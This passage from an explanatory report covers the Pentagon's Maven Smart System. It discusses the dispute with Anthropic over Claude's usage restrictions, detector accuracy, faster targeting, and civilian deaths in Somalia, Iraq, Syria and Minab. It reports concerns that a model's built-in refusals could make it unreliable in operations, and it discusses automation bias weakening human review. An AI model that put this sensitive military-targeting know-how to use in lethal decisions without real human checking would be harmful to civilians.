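Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. This use is more ambitious, and its results are harder to check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the image beneath it, but can't confirm an enemy's intention by looking at an image. Language models also produce errors worded as if they were certain.

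Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that Anthropic's model, Claude, summarises information and cannot pull a trigger. But a commander who reads only the summary depends on what the model includes. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in September 2025 that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026.

### The dispute with Anthropic

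Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude on those networks through AIP, and Claude supplied the language functions of MSS from then on. In July 2025, the CDAO gave Anthropic its own agreement, worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

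Neither limit prevented the Pentagon from using Claude in MSS if, as officials say, a person approves every strike. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

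Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits on Claude's use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that the law set sufficient limits and that a supplier should have no veto. Officials called it unworkable to argue with the company over individual uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

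Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The Pentagon also said an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, which Anthropic denied.

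On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree, but the company refused. He had threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

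On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and signed it on 3 March. Congress had created the designation to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The morning after the signing, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

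Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found that the company could do neither once it had delivered a model, and that it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

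The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. This is stronger than the sabotage argument, because a model can refuse a request even when its maker has no access to it. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

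Both rulings stand. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of the procurements that the second law covers, but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider order that its contractors stop doing any business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

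### Replacing Claude

The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of MSS to switch to another model because the software used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Any new model must also pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Users, who have spent months finding out which prompts work with Claude and where it goes wrong, would then have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

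The possible replacements come from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer xAI. OpenAI negotiated its own limits on classified use, but *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* notes that the wording leaves room for interpretation. In spring 2026 CSIS could not determine which of the three companies' models, if any, would run in MSS, and officials who discussed the system publicly that September did not name one.

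Claude is the model most likely to have supported MSS at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. The Washington Post reported that the system was using it then, and CSIS cites similar reporting. Grok is less likely to have been used in the opening strikes, because Axios reported in February that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems and that Grok was still limited to unclassified ones. Grok could have been added later in the war.

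### Contracts, users and dependence on Palantir

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the Maven Smart System with a ceiling of $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion, through 2029. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency signed a separate $28 million contract to widen access to the system.

On 25 March 2025, NATO's Communications and Information Agency bought a version of the system, MSS NATO, for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. The agency planned to have it in use within 30 days.

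MSS had more than 20,000 American users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that it had more than 100,000 by September, and he attributed the latest rise to the Iran war. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. That rate matches the first increase almost exactly, but is slightly too high for the second if the September total was only just above 100,000.

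Not all of these people choose targets. Stanley said in September that the system also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He has also said it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). His office, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

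A lack of computing power may slow the expansion. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. It has asked Congress to pay for "AI Arsenal", a program of government-owned data centres that contractors would run.

Each system that MSS replaces makes it harder for the Pentagon to leave Palantir. The company replies that MSS accepts other firms' software. In March 2026 it described cases in which detections from an outside AI system flowed into MSS, where users could ask questions about them in plain language. It also says it can work with many language models. The Pentagon has also tried to encourage competition through Open DAGIR, a CDAO scheme meant to let several vendors build on the same government data.

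Palantir's reply addresses only part of the concern. The Pentagon can add or replace components, but they still have to connect to Palantir's platform. The trouble with Claude also suggests that replacing even one component can be slow. Michael said that relying on a single AI vendor had left the Pentagon unable to turn on other models easily. He promised that it would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", but the Pentagon has made no such promise about the platform.

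## What is known about accuracy, speed, civilian harm and human control

The US military has used Maven in its wars since 2017 but has rarely disclosed which strikes Maven contributed to. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists, occasional remarks by officials, and groups that count civilian deaths.

### Where the military has used it

Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, reports that it arrived the same month at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, a base for US special forces. These dates would reconcile the conflicting accounts of where the first algorithms went. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings.

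On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls this the first time the US military had said so about particular strikes.

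Maven's part in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela is less certain, because the reports that CSIS cites mention only Claude and an unspecified Palantir system. Maven's largest known use by far has been in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

### How accurate the detectors are

By early accounts, Maven's detectors were about 80% accurate a week after the team first fielded them. Manson's book gives much lower figures. The first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's findings. Both accounts may be right, since a detector that works well on familiar terrain can fail badly elsewhere.

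Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was right about 60% of the time in tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%, according to a 2026 Air Force Times article. Snow, dense foliage, decoys and desert weather that suddenly changes how the ground looks all cause problems.

No measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. CSIS writes that MSS's performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023–2024 exercises but gives no accuracy figure. The current detectors may be much better than the ones the corps tested.

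A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a detector makes. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. One detector draws boxes around 60 of them and nothing else, so it misses 40 tanks but raises no false alarms. Another boxes all 100 tanks but also 67 tractors and fuel lorries, so only about 60% of its boxes contain a tank. Someone could describe either detector as 60% accurate.

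Engineers therefore measure both recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. They can usually raise one while lowering the other by changing the confidence score required to draw a box. An analyst looking for missile launchers may accept false alarms to get high recall, expecting a person to check every box. That setting becomes dangerous if people stop checking. Misses can also kill civilians, for instance when the software fails to detect people walking towards a target.

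### How much faster targeting has become

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps took 743 minutes (more than 12 hours) to get a target through the process. In later exercises it took less than one minute. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison favours the newer cell, because it worked on practice targets in exercises, with no civilians at risk and no enemy trying to deceive it.

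Probasco also writes that the Army wants to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. Airwars later reported that Vice Admiral Whitworth of NGA said Maven could already reach this figure. But the phrase it quotes from him is almost identical to Probasco's description of the goal, so the claim needs better evidence.

One targeting officer estimated being able to approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The estimate does not show whether the officer would give each target less thought. The software might save time only by sparing the officer from retyping coordinates and searching through other systems, or the officer might save time by looking less carefully.

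In Iran, American forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before MSS, but does not explain how it got the earlier figure. It also cites an anonymous NGA official who told Manson that language models make targeting another five times faster. Software cannot account for the whole increase, since the number of strikes also depends on the aircraft and missiles available and the targets planners have already prepared.

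The total reached 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, or about 340 a day. By July, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued into late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

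### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those for the two years after. The death figures are minimum counts of civilians killed.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
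| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Airwars also recorded civilian deaths or injuries in a larger share of strikes, up from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

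The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that American forces have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without Maven.

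Maven may have contributed to the rise in civilian deaths, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Maven made strikes safer, although deaths might have risen even more without it. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as Bot Mutiny reports it, included no count of strikes that Maven had prevented or civilians it had spared.

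A separate objection is that the military tried out immature software over Somalia, whose civilians had no say in the decision. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", but the risk to Somali civilians was no lower.

### Barisha and al-Qaim

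Two strikes reveal more about how Maven might contribute to civilian harm. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

An attack about 300 metres from the raid killed two friends of a man named Barakat and blew off his right arm. He later told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

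If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which an accuracy test would have counted as a success, but the detection led the commander to attack three civilians. ICRAC's signatories had warned of this kind of error in 2018.

The other strike, part of the February 2024 attacks, hit a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, near the Syrian border. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Moore had already said that Maven helped find that night's targets, so Airwars suggested that this was the first time any military had admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

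CENTCOM's spokesperson first answered that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. The second statement undermines the first, because investigators who could not tell whether Maven was involved could not have ruled it out.

CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that CENTCOM's answer implied the military was keeping no record of how it had chosen its targets. Without such a record, investigators cannot find out whether a detector contributed to a death or whether the same mistake has happened before.

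### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once been inside the base. Satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

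As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation into the Iran school strike, so public accounts depend largely on anonymous officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people and old information. The Decoder reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the databases were not connected.

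Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said that MSS had included the site among its recommended targets and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted the recommendations too much. With Maven, staff prepared lists of proposed targets in minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), whose headline goes further than the evidence, reports that some staff expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. No civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site, and the Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team of such specialists from ten people to one.

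These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The error was in the military's records before Maven used them, so "humans, not AI" fairly describes its origin. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, MSS turned an old mistake into a recommendation and helped people act on it before anyone had rechecked it. Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may accurately describe its duties, but some users of its software apparently believed otherwise.

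The UN mission rejected the idea that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base. It concluded that the United States had deliberately targeted the building (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*) and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The leaked findings also suggest that the missiles went where officers had aimed them. What those officers knew, or should have found out, about the building remains in dispute.

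CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to MSS. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. It still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. The changes suggest that Maven could have done more to protect civilians before the war if the Pentagon had asked.

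### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every strike. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

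MSS counts as decision support because an officer chooses the target and orders the attack, and a separate system controls the weapon. It therefore does not need the special approval that an autonomous weapon might. This classification depends on the officer's formal role, so MSS would not become an autonomous weapon under the directive even if the officer approved every recommendation without reading it.

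The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, apply more widely, to decision support as well as weapons. They require AI to be:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for how they use the system.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
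- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

CENTCOM's answer about al-Qaim is in tension with the principle of traceability. The command may not have violated the principle, which does not explicitly require a record of the software used in each strike. But auditing a detector's documentation does little to help a dead man's family if nobody can establish whether the military used the detector in the strike that killed him.

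### Whether human approval is enough

Maven's defenders argue that people make better decisions when they have better information. An officer who can see the nearby homes and clinics on one map has a better chance of sparing them than one who must search several systems. Many of the operators Manson interviewed wanted to reduce civilian harm as well as save American lives. CSIS holds that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is plausible if teams spend the saved time on checking, but CSIS presents no test of whether they do.

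Whitworth had doubts about Maven early on but came to support it strongly. In 2025, he said that NGA wanted to use AI "for everything, not just targeting", and that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. His change of mind deserves some weight because he knew the work. But by then he was running the agency responsible for much of the program, and the benefits he described were mostly speed and scale.

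Critics doubt that human approval means much at this pace. Dorsey warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without examining it, and thinks commanders are losing the skills they would need to question it. Feldstein says operators have so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes are inevitable. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target it recommended and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Because Lavender is a different system used by a different army, this account suggests a risk for Maven but doesn't show that Maven's operators do the same.

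A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has time to examine the target, has some information that does not come from the same database, and can refuse without penalty. At Minab, the person seems to have lacked that independent information. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision there. He is probably right, but that person could have studied the screen carefully and still seen a military site. The Pentagon could test the safeguard by measuring how often reviewers reject Maven's recommendations and how many planted errors they catch.

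Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, puts less weight on whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

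International negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons instead. In the week of 18 November 2026, countries met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Such a treaty would probably not cover Maven, because the definition under discussion includes only systems that both select a target and strike it.
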